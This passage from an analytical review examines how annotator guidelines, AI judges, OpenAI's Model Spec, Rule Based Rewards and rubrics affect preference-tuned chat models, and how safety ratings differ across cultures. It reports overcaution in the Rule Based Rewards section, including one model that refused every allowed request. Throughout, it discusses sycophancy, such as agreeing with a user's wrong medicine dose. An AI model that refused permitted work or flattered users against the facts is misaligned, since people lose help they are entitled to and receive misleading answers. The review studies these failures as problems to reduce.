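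DeepMind relied on training its annotators, who first worked through five to ten practice tasks and saw the expert answer and an explanation after each. For the rating tasks, DeepMind used data only from people who then passed at least 75% of its comprehension checks.

| Project | Annotators | Selection or training | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors; of 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American | Screening against researchers' labels | 73% between annotators |
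| Anthropic's assistant | Mainly US crowdworkers, about 30 of them regulars | Spot-checks of their writing | 63% between crowdworkers and researchers |
| Sparrow | UK residents with a degree and English as their first language; 81% White | Practice tasks and comprehension checks | 67% on the best of three answers |

These agreement figures aren't directly comparable. Two people who choose at random agree half the time when there are two answers but only a third of the time when there are three, so Sparrow's 67% is further above chance than Anthropic's 63%.

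The InstructGPT figures suggest that neither screening nor clear instructions guarantee that annotators will agree. Annotators whom OpenAI had not screened agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more often than the screened group. All 19 people who answered OpenAI's survey said the instructions made clear what to do, yet the screened annotators disagreed in more than a quarter of cases. They may have understood the guidelines but differed over how to apply them.

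### What developers have disclosed since 2022

Accounts this detailed have become rare. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents on six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for answers to ten questions, including how developers hire, select and prepare annotators. OpenAI had published nothing new about its annotators since InstructGPT. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that it used several "data work platforms", which recruit and manage the workers. Google said it considered gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but didn't make clear whether these included preference labelling. Xu and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that reporting on annotators' backgrounds and training virtually stopped after 2022.

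Chalkidis also found that developers seldom explain which aim should take priority when two conflict. OpenAI reported that it had trained GPT-5 to reduce sycophancy but did not say who did the judging or what instructions they had.

A survey of documents can't show what companies do in private. A developer may train its annotators thoroughly but keep the details from competitors. Without those details, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change in a model's behaviour came from new guidelines, different annotators or an AI judge. The survey was last updated in September 2025, so it also misses anything developers have disclosed since.

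Public datasets add a little information. Anthropic released about 160,000 comparisons from its 2022 project. The HelpSteer2 dataset originally gave only the average of five annotators' scores, but Xu and colleagues note that a later release includes each annotator's score. Researchers can now tell whether the annotators all gave middling scores or disagreed sharply. However, individual scores don't by themselves reveal who the annotators were or what guidelines they followed.

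### From labelling instructions to behaviour specifications

Developers now give much of the judging to language models, which also need instructions. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes the prompts for one such judge. To measure harmlessness, the researchers told the model that it was an expert rater and asked whether an answer was harmful, yes or no. They told it to consider, among other things, whether the answer gave "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care". For another dataset, they asked it to predict which of two answers Reddit readers would upvote, noting that people often upvote what they find interesting and entertaining. A judge that followed the Reddit prompt well would favour popular answers whether or not they were true.

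Anthropic adopted AI judges early. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), people still labelled answers for helpfulness, but a language model judged their harmlessness using a list of written principles. Anthropic then published a constitution for Claude, which it used to train Claude 2 in 2023. According to Chalkidis, some of its principles drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and others encouraged the model to consider non-Western perspectives. Researchers working with Anthropic also tried principles written with input from the public.

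According to Anthropic, the AI judge applying the constitution "pulls one of these principles each time" it compares two answers, and uses every principle many times during training. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes this explanation and points out that it leaves open which principle should prevail in a conflict.

In their example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. A good answer should be accurate, refer the user to an expert and avoid causing alarm. An annotator who cares most about avoiding alarm might prefer an answer that says nothing is wrong, while one who cares most about expert help would choose an answer that sends the user to a doctor. Guidelines that list all three aims without ranking them leave this choice to the annotator. Buyl and colleagues studied two public safety datasets, one of them Anthropic's, and concluded that annotators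 often made such choices arbitrarily.

OpenAI's main public document on model behaviour is the Model Spec, first published in May 2024. A later version grew to 63 pages and moved away from extreme caution on sensitive topics, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), users and developers cannot override the document's hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm, but they can override defaults, such as avoiding sycophancy. Truthfulness and objectivity are firmer defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, and they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A model that changes its account of the facts because the user seems to want a different one would break that provision.

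The Spec also addresses moralising. In one example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI approves a reply that goes straight to the plan and marks one that begins with ethical questions as a violation. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company also clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises, a problem its evaluation instructions had covered with the question about Hillary Clinton.

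Paired examples like the tobacco one resemble the comparisons that annotators make, and OpenAI describes them as aids for "models (and humans)". But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) isn't a labelling manual. OpenAI calls it "an interface, not an implementation" and acknowledges that the public version may leave out details. Readers can learn from it how OpenAI wants a model to behave, but not what a contractor reads before comparing two answers or how often an AI judge compares them instead.

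They also can't infer a model's labels from its failures. OpenAI writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and it admits that training can accidentally teach models to act against the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow the document. A model could fail a test because its labels were bad, because good labels didn't generalise, or because OpenAI hadn't yet trained for that provision.

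### Whose standard annotators should apply

Published guidelines are often unclear about whose standard annotators should use. OpenAI told annotators to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that an annotator could judge this by OpenAI's policy, their own judgement or the standards of the community. Coyne suggests that annotators applying different standards may partly explain why agreement between them is often low.

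He distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can be an extension of the designers, giving the answers the designers would give if they had time. They can provide evidence about something the designers don't know, either a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, or a community's opinion, such as whether it finds a word offensive. Or they can have authority of their own, so that the designers have reason to accept their decision even when they think it's wrong, as people accept the result of a fair vote. Each role calls for a different pool of annotators and different guidelines.

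| Role | Suitable pool | Typical question | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Against the designers' own labels | Majority choice |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | By agreement between annotators | Usually majority choice |
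| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement or designers' labels | The share on each side |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement or designers' labels | A rule that people can accept as fair |

The difference matters for sycophancy. Suppose a user is mistaken about the dose of a medicine, and one answer corrects them while the other agrees. The developer should ask someone with medical knowledge which answer is right. If it instead asks an ordinary crowdworker which answer they prefer, it treats a factual question as a matter of taste, and the crowdworker may choose the wrong answer because it is more pleasant.

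No fact settles the care-home question. Coyne thinks that where reasonable people persistently disagree, developers can use annotators either as an extension of the company, to reproduce its view, or as an authority. The company can remove annotators who stress duty if it uses them as an extension, but not if it uses them as an authority, because their claim to authority rests on representing everyone. A developer that recruits a varied pool and then screens out those who disagree with its staff removes the variety it sought.

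Coyne therefore recommends separate labelling processes for separate qualities. For example, a company could decide on its chatbot's tone, while a representative group decides how the chatbot handles political controversies. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts in the final reward, as DeepMind did with its formula for Sparrow. Coyne acknowledges this but replies that any method must weigh the qualities somehow, so developers should also ask which role suits that decision.

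Real projects don't always fit the categories neatly. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI wrote that it was aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". He classes Anthropic's project as evidence because crowdworkers used their own judgement, though he notes that the Slack discussions diluted it. He also classes Sparrow as evidence, because breaking a rule looks like an objective matter. This is more doubtful, since DeepMind wrote the rules, taught annotators with its own expert answers and discarded ratings from those who failed its checks. Coyne himself treats testing people against the designers' labels as a mark of extension. But he allows for designers who want annotators to track an independent standard, and Sparrow may be such a case.

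Coyne's two examples of authority are research methods. One lets whoever builds a classifier choose which groups of annotators decide its output, and the other gives priority in training to the groups that a model serves worst. Neither involves a chatbot company that agreed to be bound by its annotators. Coyne argues that people who work for a company under its instructions can still have authority over it, just as independent agencies can constrain the governments that create them. The comparison holds only if the company stays out of the decision once it has set up the process.

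When a company writes the principles for an AI judge, it uses the model to apply its own judgement. But the model interprets words like "harmful" based on how its pretraining text uses them, so its labels may differ from what the company intended.

Mixing up the roles can also hide who is responsible. A company might claim that its model reflects the public's values while choosing annotators who agree with its staff and overruling them in hard cases. The annotators would then seem responsible, although the company had kept control. OpenAI is more open about this with its Model Spec. It takes comments from outsiders but presents the document as its own, and its staff write and approve the changes.

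Coyne makes an argument about what annotators should do. He doesn't measure how they respond to different instructions, but he calls for experiments to test this.

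## Measurements of whether clearer guidelines help

No known study measures how rewording human annotators' guidelines changes the behaviour of a finished chat model. Some researchers have instead compared how well annotators agree before and after a rewrite, and others have given an AI judge different rules and trained a model on its choices.

### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers at Meta sharply raised agreement among annotators by revising their instructions over several pilot rounds while building *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a test set for reward models that judge answers about images. For every item, three expert annotators judged whether each of two answers was correct and which one was better.

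In the pilots, some annotators marked answers down over details that nobody could settle, such as whether a puddle on a garage floor was water or oil. The new instructions told them to look only for major errors and explained what counted as a major error of vision, reasoning or knowledge. Serious omissions also counted as errors, so "This is a photo of a person" would fail as a detailed caption even if it was true.

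After these changes, the share of cases in which all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%. The rate of "non-disagreement" on which answer was better rose from 63% to 75%. The first rise means that agreement between pairs of annotators went from 74% to 83%, because when three people answer yes or no and don't all agree, exactly one of the three pairs still matches.

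This was a comparison of successive rounds, not a randomised experiment, so practice or a different mix of items could explain part of the rise in agreement. The rewrite also narrowed the question, so annotators stopped disagreeing about the puddle partly because they no longer had to judge it. That is sensible when the disputed detail doesn't matter, but a developer could also hide an important disagreement this way, for example by telling annotators to judge only the spelling on the care-home question.

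Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) provide better evidence that clear instructions cause better labels. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, they randomly assigned 307 annotators to different instructions for labelling images. They used the legal distinction between a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, and a standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, which leaves the driver or the judge to decide what is excessive. Annotators with clear rules were about 14% more accurate than those with vague standards. A bonus for accuracy improved it by about 3%.

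Annotators took longer when they had rules. Those with both rules and a bonus needed 3.4 seconds per image, 32% longer than those with neither, but they were also the most accurate group, at about 87%.

The researchers could measure accuracy in this experiment because each item had a correct label. Many preference judgements have no correct label, and "choose the more helpful answer" is a standard in the legal sense. Developers can turn parts of that standard into rules, for example by telling annotators to reject any answer that confirms a user's factual mistake. It is harder to write a rule for how warm an answer can be before it becomes flattery.

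### How much the rules leave to annotators

Buyl and colleagues use the term alignment discretion for the choices that guidelines leave to annotators. To measure it, they apply each written principle separately to a pair of answers and see which answer it favours.

An annotator might be given three principles: be helpful, avoid harm, and refer people to experts. If someone needs the emergency number, "911" is a better answer than "You should call the emergency telephone number", and no principle favours the vaguer reply. Buyl and colleagues call this consensus, and it leaves the annotator no discretion. If someone asks what to do about a symptom, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, but "See a doctor" refers them to an expert. The principles then conflict, and the annotator has to decide which matters more. In the remaining case, indifference, no principle favours either answer, so the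 choice depends on something the guidelines don't mention.

Adding principles doesn't necessarily reduce discretion. A new principle may settle pairs that the others left open, but it can also conflict with them. Making principles narrower removes some conflicts but leaves more pairs that no principle covers.

Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles from an earlier public consultation to two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4o to judge which answer in each pair each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in roughly 15% to 20% of pairs, and the rest showed consensus or indifference. Where there was consensus, the human label contradicted it in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

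Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, which is too strong. The original annotators never saw these 21 principles, so they can't have disobeyed them. A "consensus" can also rest on a single principle if the other 20 favour neither answer, and GPT-4o may have misjudged what a principle implied. When asked to choose between the answers directly, GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which is expected because the consensus came from its own judgements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% of cases in HH-RLHF and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. These two models therefore mostly agreed with the consensus GPT-4o found, although models trained on similar text may share mistakes.

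In the same study, the researchers used the conflicts between principles to work out how strongly the human labels favoured each one. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories and avoiding racism ranked high, while being helpful ranked low, which suits a dataset about avoiding harm. Reward models trained on the labels learned this order fairly well, reversing between 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles. Tuning language models with those reward models did not bring them closer to this order. Llama-3 8B reversed 69% of pairs before tuning and 71% after, and Mistral-7B went from 39% to 44%.

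If this holds generally, developers could write clear guidelines, get consistent labels and still fail to pass on the intended priorities. However, the researchers tested the tuned models by asking them which of two answers was better. A model can learn to write different answers without becoming a better judge of other models' answers, so the result is weak evidence about the answers users would have received.

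### Ambiguity in behaviour specifications

OpenAI's Model Spec is much more detailed than a list of 21 principles, but readers can still disagree about what it requires. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 410,000 requests that force a model to trade one value against another. In one, a user about to address a company board asks for a paragraph stating, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely cut IT costs by 50%.

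The researchers collected answers from twelve models and had a language model score how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 to 6. They used the spread of the scores to measure how much the models disagreed. Three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then read the full Model Spec and decided by majority vote whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it.

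The judges faulted all five answers in 9.7% of cases where the OpenAI models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues infer that the Spec is often at fault, because if five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. They repeatedly found a conflict, for example, between assuming that users have good intentions and withholding risky information. When a request could serve either research or harm, complying breaks the second provision and refusing breaks the first.

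Zhang and colleagues' statistics don't prove this explanation. The requests on which models disagree may be harder, and five models from one company may share weaknesses. They examined individual cases for contradictions, but they didn't correct the Spec and train a new model to see whether its behaviour improved. They also designed their requests to be difficult, so the failure rates don't show how often ordinary users run into an ambiguous provision.

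The disagreements between judges are more direct evidence of ambiguity. Each pair of the three judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. Overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The choice of judge can change the findings a great deal. When an objection from any one judge was enough, instead of a majority, the share of high-disagreement requests on which all five models failed rose from 9.7% to 49.4%.

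In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. The model supplied a list of other topics. o3 rated the answer acceptable because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet's assessment was that leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. Human annotators could disagree in the same way, and telling them to "be truthful" would not help, because the disagreement is about whether an omission can be untruthful.

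Zhang and colleagues' reading of the Spec is sometimes open to dispute. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The researchers consider this a violation because, under the Spec, models should present any point on the spectrum of opinion and may write a plain business plan for a tobacco company. But the vaccine essay differs from the business plan because it would have to argue for a false conclusion, while the plan need not contain anything false.

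They also found that complying with the Spec doesn't guarantee a good answer. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon from household items, every OpenAI model refused. Some refusals suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternative, but the judges passed them all. Guidelines that only state what to refuse give annotators no reason to prefer the more useful refusal.

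Shorter rules caused even more disagreement in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and asked five open models whether answers in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

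Part of this disagreement may come from how the rules were adapted. Under the constitution, a judge chooses which of two answers better fits a principle, while the adapted version requires every answer to satisfy it. For example, a judge comparing two soup recipes can say that neither shows more concern for humanity, but has no sensible way to decide whether one recipe shows a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

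The researchers then told all the judges to interpret the rules in the same way, using twelve strategies modelled on how courts read laws. One strategy keeps to the narrow meaning of the words, for example, and another follows the rule's broader purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of judges who give each verdict. With five judges, entropy is 0 when they are unanimous, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was usually highest or nearly highest when the judges had no guidance on interpretation. Many strategies reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few reduced it on the rule about humanity's benefit. Rewriting ambiguous rules also made the judges more consistent.

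Judges can share a bad interpretation. If they all take "harm" to mean physical injury, they may all agree that flattery is harmless. He, Nadeem and colleagues measured how consistent the verdicts were, but didn't train a model on them.

### Rule Based Rewards

In 2024, OpenAI tested a set of detailed rules for how tuned models should behave, partly in response to problems with human labels. For example, some annotators favoured a US suicide hotline. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) explains that correcting such labels often means paying for new ones.

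Their method starts with a policy that sorts requests into three kinds. The model should briefly refuse some, such as requests for help with a crime. It should gently decline others, such as requests for methods of self-harm, and acknowledge the person's distress. It should comply with the rest, including harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The researchers then broke the policy into propositions, which are statements about an answer that are either true or false. One is that the answer contains a short apology, and another is that it criticises the user. A language model acts as the grader and estimates how likely each proposition is to be true. These estimates enter the reward directly:

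total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

The helpfulness reward comes from an ordinary reward model, trained on human choices unrelated to safety. Each φ is a number based on the grader's estimates, such as the probability that an answer is judgmental, and each w is a weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that ideal answers scored above flawed ones, and flawed ones above unacceptable ones.

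Suppose, with invented numbers, that the helpfulness reward is 0.5 for a plain refusal and 0.8 for a refusal with a lecture, and that the weight for judgmental language is −2. If the grader assigns a 5% probability that the plain refusal is judgmental and a 90% probability that the lecture is, the total rewards are 0.4 and −1.0, so training now favours the plain refusal. A developer could handle the hotline similarly, by adding a proposition about phone numbers that don't work where the user lives and refitting the weights.

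Mu and colleagues compared a model with no safety data, one with human safety labels, and one that used Rule Based Rewards. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

| Safety training | Answers free of disallowed content | Allowed requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
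| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 combines the two percentages, a and b, into one score, 2ab/(a + b), which is low when either percentage is low. The model trained on human labels was the safest, but it refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered. The model trained with Rule Based Rewards avoided most of these refusals but allowed slightly more disallowed content.

F1 gives both kinds of failure equal weight, which a developer might not. It also depends on the prompts. In this test, the model without safety training had a higher F1 than the one trained on human labels. But on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automated grader found that it avoided unsafe content only 69% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the model trained on human labels and 96% for the one trained with Rule Based Rewards.

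The improvement from 91.7 to 97.1 doesn't show that clearer guidelines help, because the human annotators had detailed guidelines too. They had worked on similar prompts for months, and their instructions specified which scores to give to a perfect refusal, a long-winded one and an answer with disallowed content. Rule Based Rewards replaced these annotators with a language model and one overall rating with many small questions. It also added the result directly to the reward, instead of first training a reward model to imitate the safety labels. Any of these changes could have produced the improvement.

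A separate test shows that the grader's capability matters as well as the wording. When the researchers used less capable models as graders, the tuned models refused more of the requests they should have answered. The smallest grader judged only 44% of propositions correctly, compared with 94% for the largest.

The study's best evidence about instructions comes from a mistake in the instructions OpenAI gave its annotators. The researchers asked them to collect varied answers to each prompt and rate them, but didn't say how often the answers to allowed requests should include a refusal. Only a third of the data for allowed requests included one. Across the safety data, refusals appeared three times as often as good answers than as bad ones. The safety labels made up 1% of the reward model's training data, but the reward model learned to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers.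 The first model that OpenAI trained on these human labels refused every allowed request in the test.

The researchers then replaced one of the weaker answers to each allowed request with a refusal and trained again. The new model, which is the one with human labels in the table, no longer refused everything. A gap in the instructions had apparently caused extreme over-refusal in a finished model, even though annotators may have correctly rated every answer they saw. Guidelines therefore also need to cover which answers annotators compare. But the researchers changed the data directly, so the result doesn't show that better wording alone would have prevented the problem.

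### When more detailed criteria help or hurt

AI judges make it easier to test labelling instructions, because one judge can label the same answers under several sets of instructions. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *AIR*, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge. For each set of instructions, they tuned a version of Tülu 3 8B on 30,000 pairs and averaged its scores on five benchmarks covering chat, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

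| Instructions to the AI judge | Average score after tuning |
|---|---|
| Compare two answers | 41.47 |
| Compare two answers, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Compare two answers and explain the choice | 41.75 |
| Compare and explain, with general guidelines | 41.23 |
| Compare and explain, with detailed guidelines for the task | 40.33 |
| Score one answer at a time, without guidelines | 43.45 |

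He, Zhang and colleagues conclude that simple instructions work better and suggest that checklists restrict the judge too much. The highest-scoring version is weak evidence for this because it also changed the task from comparing answers to rating them one at a time. In the fairest comparison, between the versions that asked for an explanation, general guidelines lowered the average by 0.5 points and detailed ones lowered it by another 0.9. Differences this small could arise by chance between training runs, so it is safer to conclude that the guidelines didn't help than that they did harm.

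A language model also wrote the detailed guidelines, and they may not have been good. These benchmarks do not measure whether a model flatters its users or refuses too much, so a guideline against flattery could work without improving the model's score in mathematics.

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) focused on the quality of the criteria. They gave two small AI judges pairs of answers in which the worse answer was more polished. Some judges also received a rubric, a checklist of yes-or-no questions written for the particular prompt. The judges' underlying models had written these rubrics, and GPT-5 rated their quality.

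| Rubric | Accuracy of Tülu 3 judge | Accuracy of Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The judges did worse with poor rubrics than with none, and a random rubric made little difference. But the test is partly circular, because GPT-5 rated a rubric more highly if it separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. The good rubrics were therefore partly those that pointed to the correct choice. Someone who writes guidelines before seeing the answers can't select them this way, so the gap between good and poor rubrics probably overstates what careful writing could achieve, though it shows that these judges would follow poor rubrics.

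Kawabata and Sugawara then trained a judge to ignore misleading rubrics and a second model to write useful ones. They used the judge's choices to tune chat models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a separate AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, Tülu 3's length-corrected win rate was 25.0%, compared with 19.0% when it was tuned using a judge without rubrics. For Qwen3, the rates were 40.9% and 38.2%. Better criteria may have contributed to these gains, but so may the judge's extra training.

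Rubrics produced a larger improvement in medicine. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model by reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o-mini scoring its answers to health questions. They then tested the model on a set of HealthBench questions, for which doctors had written marking criteria. The model scored 23.9% when GPT-4o-mini had simply marked each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and 35.9% when it had used a rubric for each question.

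A language model that had seen a good reference answer wrote those rubrics, so they included what a correct reply should contain as well as how to mark it. Giving the judge the reference answer without a rubric already raised the score to 31.7%. The score was 32.0% with rubrics written without a reference answer and 34.8% with rubrics written by human experts. HealthBench also marks answers against rubrics, which favours a model trained on them. However, in a separate experiment on science questions, the rubrics improved results by up to 7% in relative terms on a multiple-choice test, where that advantage doesn't apply.

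Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic list for every prompt, with items such as whether the answer was concise and contained correct information. It did worse than rubrics written for each question, which may partly explain why the detailed guidelines in *AIR* didn't help. Telling a judge to prefer correct information does little if the judge can't tell which information is correct. A note that the safe dose is half of what the user thinks is much more useful, because the judge can then recognise an answer that flatters the user by agreeing.

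Human annotators may benefit in the same way. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared labels that the same annotators made under three conditions. Their labels improved the reward model's average score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and two answers, and by 1.1 points when they also had guidelines and notes on each item, such as how controversial it was and what qualities a good answer needed. The gain was largest, at 3.2 points, when they could also use search engines and leading language models, which no rewording of the guidelines would have allowed. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the notes, and it measures only the reward model.

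### Randomised tests that reach a trained model

The closest randomised test with human annotators changed the layout of the labelling form but not the definitions. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 people labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They all read the same definitions and examples in a tutorial. Some then answered the hate speech and offensive language questions on one screen, while others answered them on separate screens or went through all their tweets once for each question.

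Annotators who saw both questions on one screen called 51.6% of the tweets offensive, compared with 54.4% to 59.0% in the other groups. The share labelled as hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across the groups. Kern and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on each group's labels, using the language model BERT. The classifier trained on the single-screen labels was the least accurate at recognising offensive language, at 77.2%, while the others reached 79.2% to 80.2%. These figures average the accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets. Because the researchers assigned annotators at random and gave every group the same tweets, they could attribute these differences to the labelling form.

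Their classifiers only learned to predict labels, whereas preference tuning can amplify a small change in the labels. If an effect of similar size cut annotators' preference for flattery from 55% to 48%, the tuned model's flattery would fall from 88% to 31% under the earlier formula with a penalty weight of 0.1. Real training may not follow that formula, so the effect needs to be measured in a finished model.

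A developer could measure whether clearer guidelines help by randomly giving annotators one of two versions and having both groups compare the same answers. It would then tune otherwise identical models on each set of labels, repeat the training several times to allow for chance, and test the models for flattery and over-refusal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the preference for flattery from 55% to 50%, it would need about 1,600 independent labels for each version, and more if each person labelled many items. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT alone, so the number of labels is unlikely to be the obstacle. Companies may have run such tests privately, but none of the developers' accounts from 2022 describes one.

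## Rating studies of how labels differ between groups and within one person

Annotators who follow the same instructions still give different labels. These differences can be between groups, between individuals, or between one person's answers at different times. A more diverse pool of annotators brings new views into the data, but it doesn't make each person's answers more consistent.

### Many people rating the same items

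Most preference data can't separate differences between annotators from differences between items, because only a few people judge each item. If an annotator in Mumbai calls one conversation unsafe and an annotator in Ohio calls another safe, the difference may come from the people or from the conversations. Rating studies avoid this problem by having many people judge the same items.

In DICES-990, a leading example, 119 people in the United States and India rated the safety of 990 chatbot conversations, with an average of 52 ratings for each. A small group of raters can miss disagreement. If half of all possible raters would object to a conversation, three chosen at random will still be unanimous a quarter of the time. With 52 raters, the measured share of objections is typically off by only 7 percentage points.

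Even 52 ratings are too few to compare the two countries on a single conversation. With 26 raters from each, the difference between the countries typically has an error of 14 points, so only a very large gap would be detectable. Researchers therefore look for patterns across hundreds of items.

In PRISM, about 1,300 people from many countries rated their own conversations with chatbots, so each of the roughly 7,500 conversations has only one rater. This design shows how people judge answers to their own questions, but it makes group differences harder to interpret. If people in one country ask more about politics, and chatbots handle politics badly, those people may give lower ratings even if they are as lenient as everyone else.

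Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed eight datasets of this general kind, including these four, in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*.

| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Items | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 119 | 990 | 52 |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | About 1,300 | About 7,500 | 1 |
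| D3 | Offensiveness of texts | About 4,300 | About 4,600 | 30 |
| DIVE | Safety of AI-generated images | 636 | About 1,000 | 32 |

Saakyan and colleagues searched major conferences and followed citations from well-known datasets, which gave them 1,062 candidate records. Only eight reported both raters' demographic details and a geographic indicator of their culture, such as country of birth. They call this a systemic lack of reporting. Eight out of 1,062 probably overstates the problem, since a search for words like "culture", "dataset" and "safety" also turns up papers without any human safety ratings. But none of the eight balanced its raters by both culture and demographics.

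### How much a rater's group explains

The researchers defined culture using the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries on two scales drawn from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to self-expression. Countries with similar values and histories form cultural zones, which can span continents. The Latin American zone, for example, includes Guatemala and the Philippines. Where possible, the researchers assigned raters to the zone of the country where they were born or had lived longest, because recent immigrants may not share the values of their new country.

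They then split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's severity + remainder

A multilevel model estimates all the parts together, including each rater's strictness and each item's severity, so a rater who happened to receive many offensive texts doesn't look strict for that reason alone. The researchers then used age, gender and ethnicity, or cultural zone, to predict part of each rater's strictness. If the unexplained variance between raters fell from 100 to 95, for example, group membership explained 5% of that variance.

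| Dataset | Variance between raters explained by demographics | Explained by cultural zone |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| PRISM | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| D3 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| DIVE | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Average of all eight datasets | 5.2% | 5.1% |

Cultural zone improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets even when the model already included demographics. It explained another 4.6% of the variance on average, so it isn't just a stand-in for age, gender or ethnicity. The figure for demographics in D3 may be low because D3 did not record ethnicity.

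The averages depend heavily on one dataset, CulturalFrames, in which people rated AI-generated images for stereotypes. Cultural zone explained 18.4% of the variance between raters in that dataset. But raters from each culture saw a different set of images, so this figure could reflect differences between the images rather than between the people. Without CulturalFrames, the average for cultural zone falls to 3.2%.

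A group difference that explains 5% of the variance between raters is of little use for predicting how any individual will rate. If two groups of equal size differ this much in strictness, and strictness follows a bell curve within each group, a random member of the stricter group will be stricter than a random member of the other group only 63% of the time.

### How small group effects can change verdicts

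Saakyan and colleagues nevertheless estimate that about 10% of items could pass as safe if the pool lacked raters from one part of the cultural map. For this analysis, they divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that exactly one quadrant would call unsafe. They scored each item with

S = H₁ × (1 − H₂) × (1 − H₃) × (1 − H₄)

H is the probability, given the ratings, that most people in a quadrant would call the item unsafe, and H₁ is this probability for the quadrant that objects. The formula leaves out any quadrant with too few ratings. An item counts as culturally sensitive if S is above 0.5 for one quadrant.

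One comment in D3 attacks the Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries called it harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. If only these two groups are counted, H is 0.002 for the first and 0.98 for the second, so S is 0.98.

Culturally sensitive items made up 13.9% of DIVE, 13.1% of DICES-990 and 10.9% of D3. In all three datasets, raters in the quadrant with traditional and survival values were the group that most often objected alone. This group accounted for 107 of the 130 sensitive conversations in DICES-990.

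This can be true even though groups explain little of the variance between raters, because the model measures a general tendency across items rather than the verdict on each one. For example, two groups might object equally often to 90 of 100 items, while 80% of one group and 20% of the other object to each of the remaining ten. The average gap would be only 6 points, but the majority verdicts would differ on a tenth of the items.

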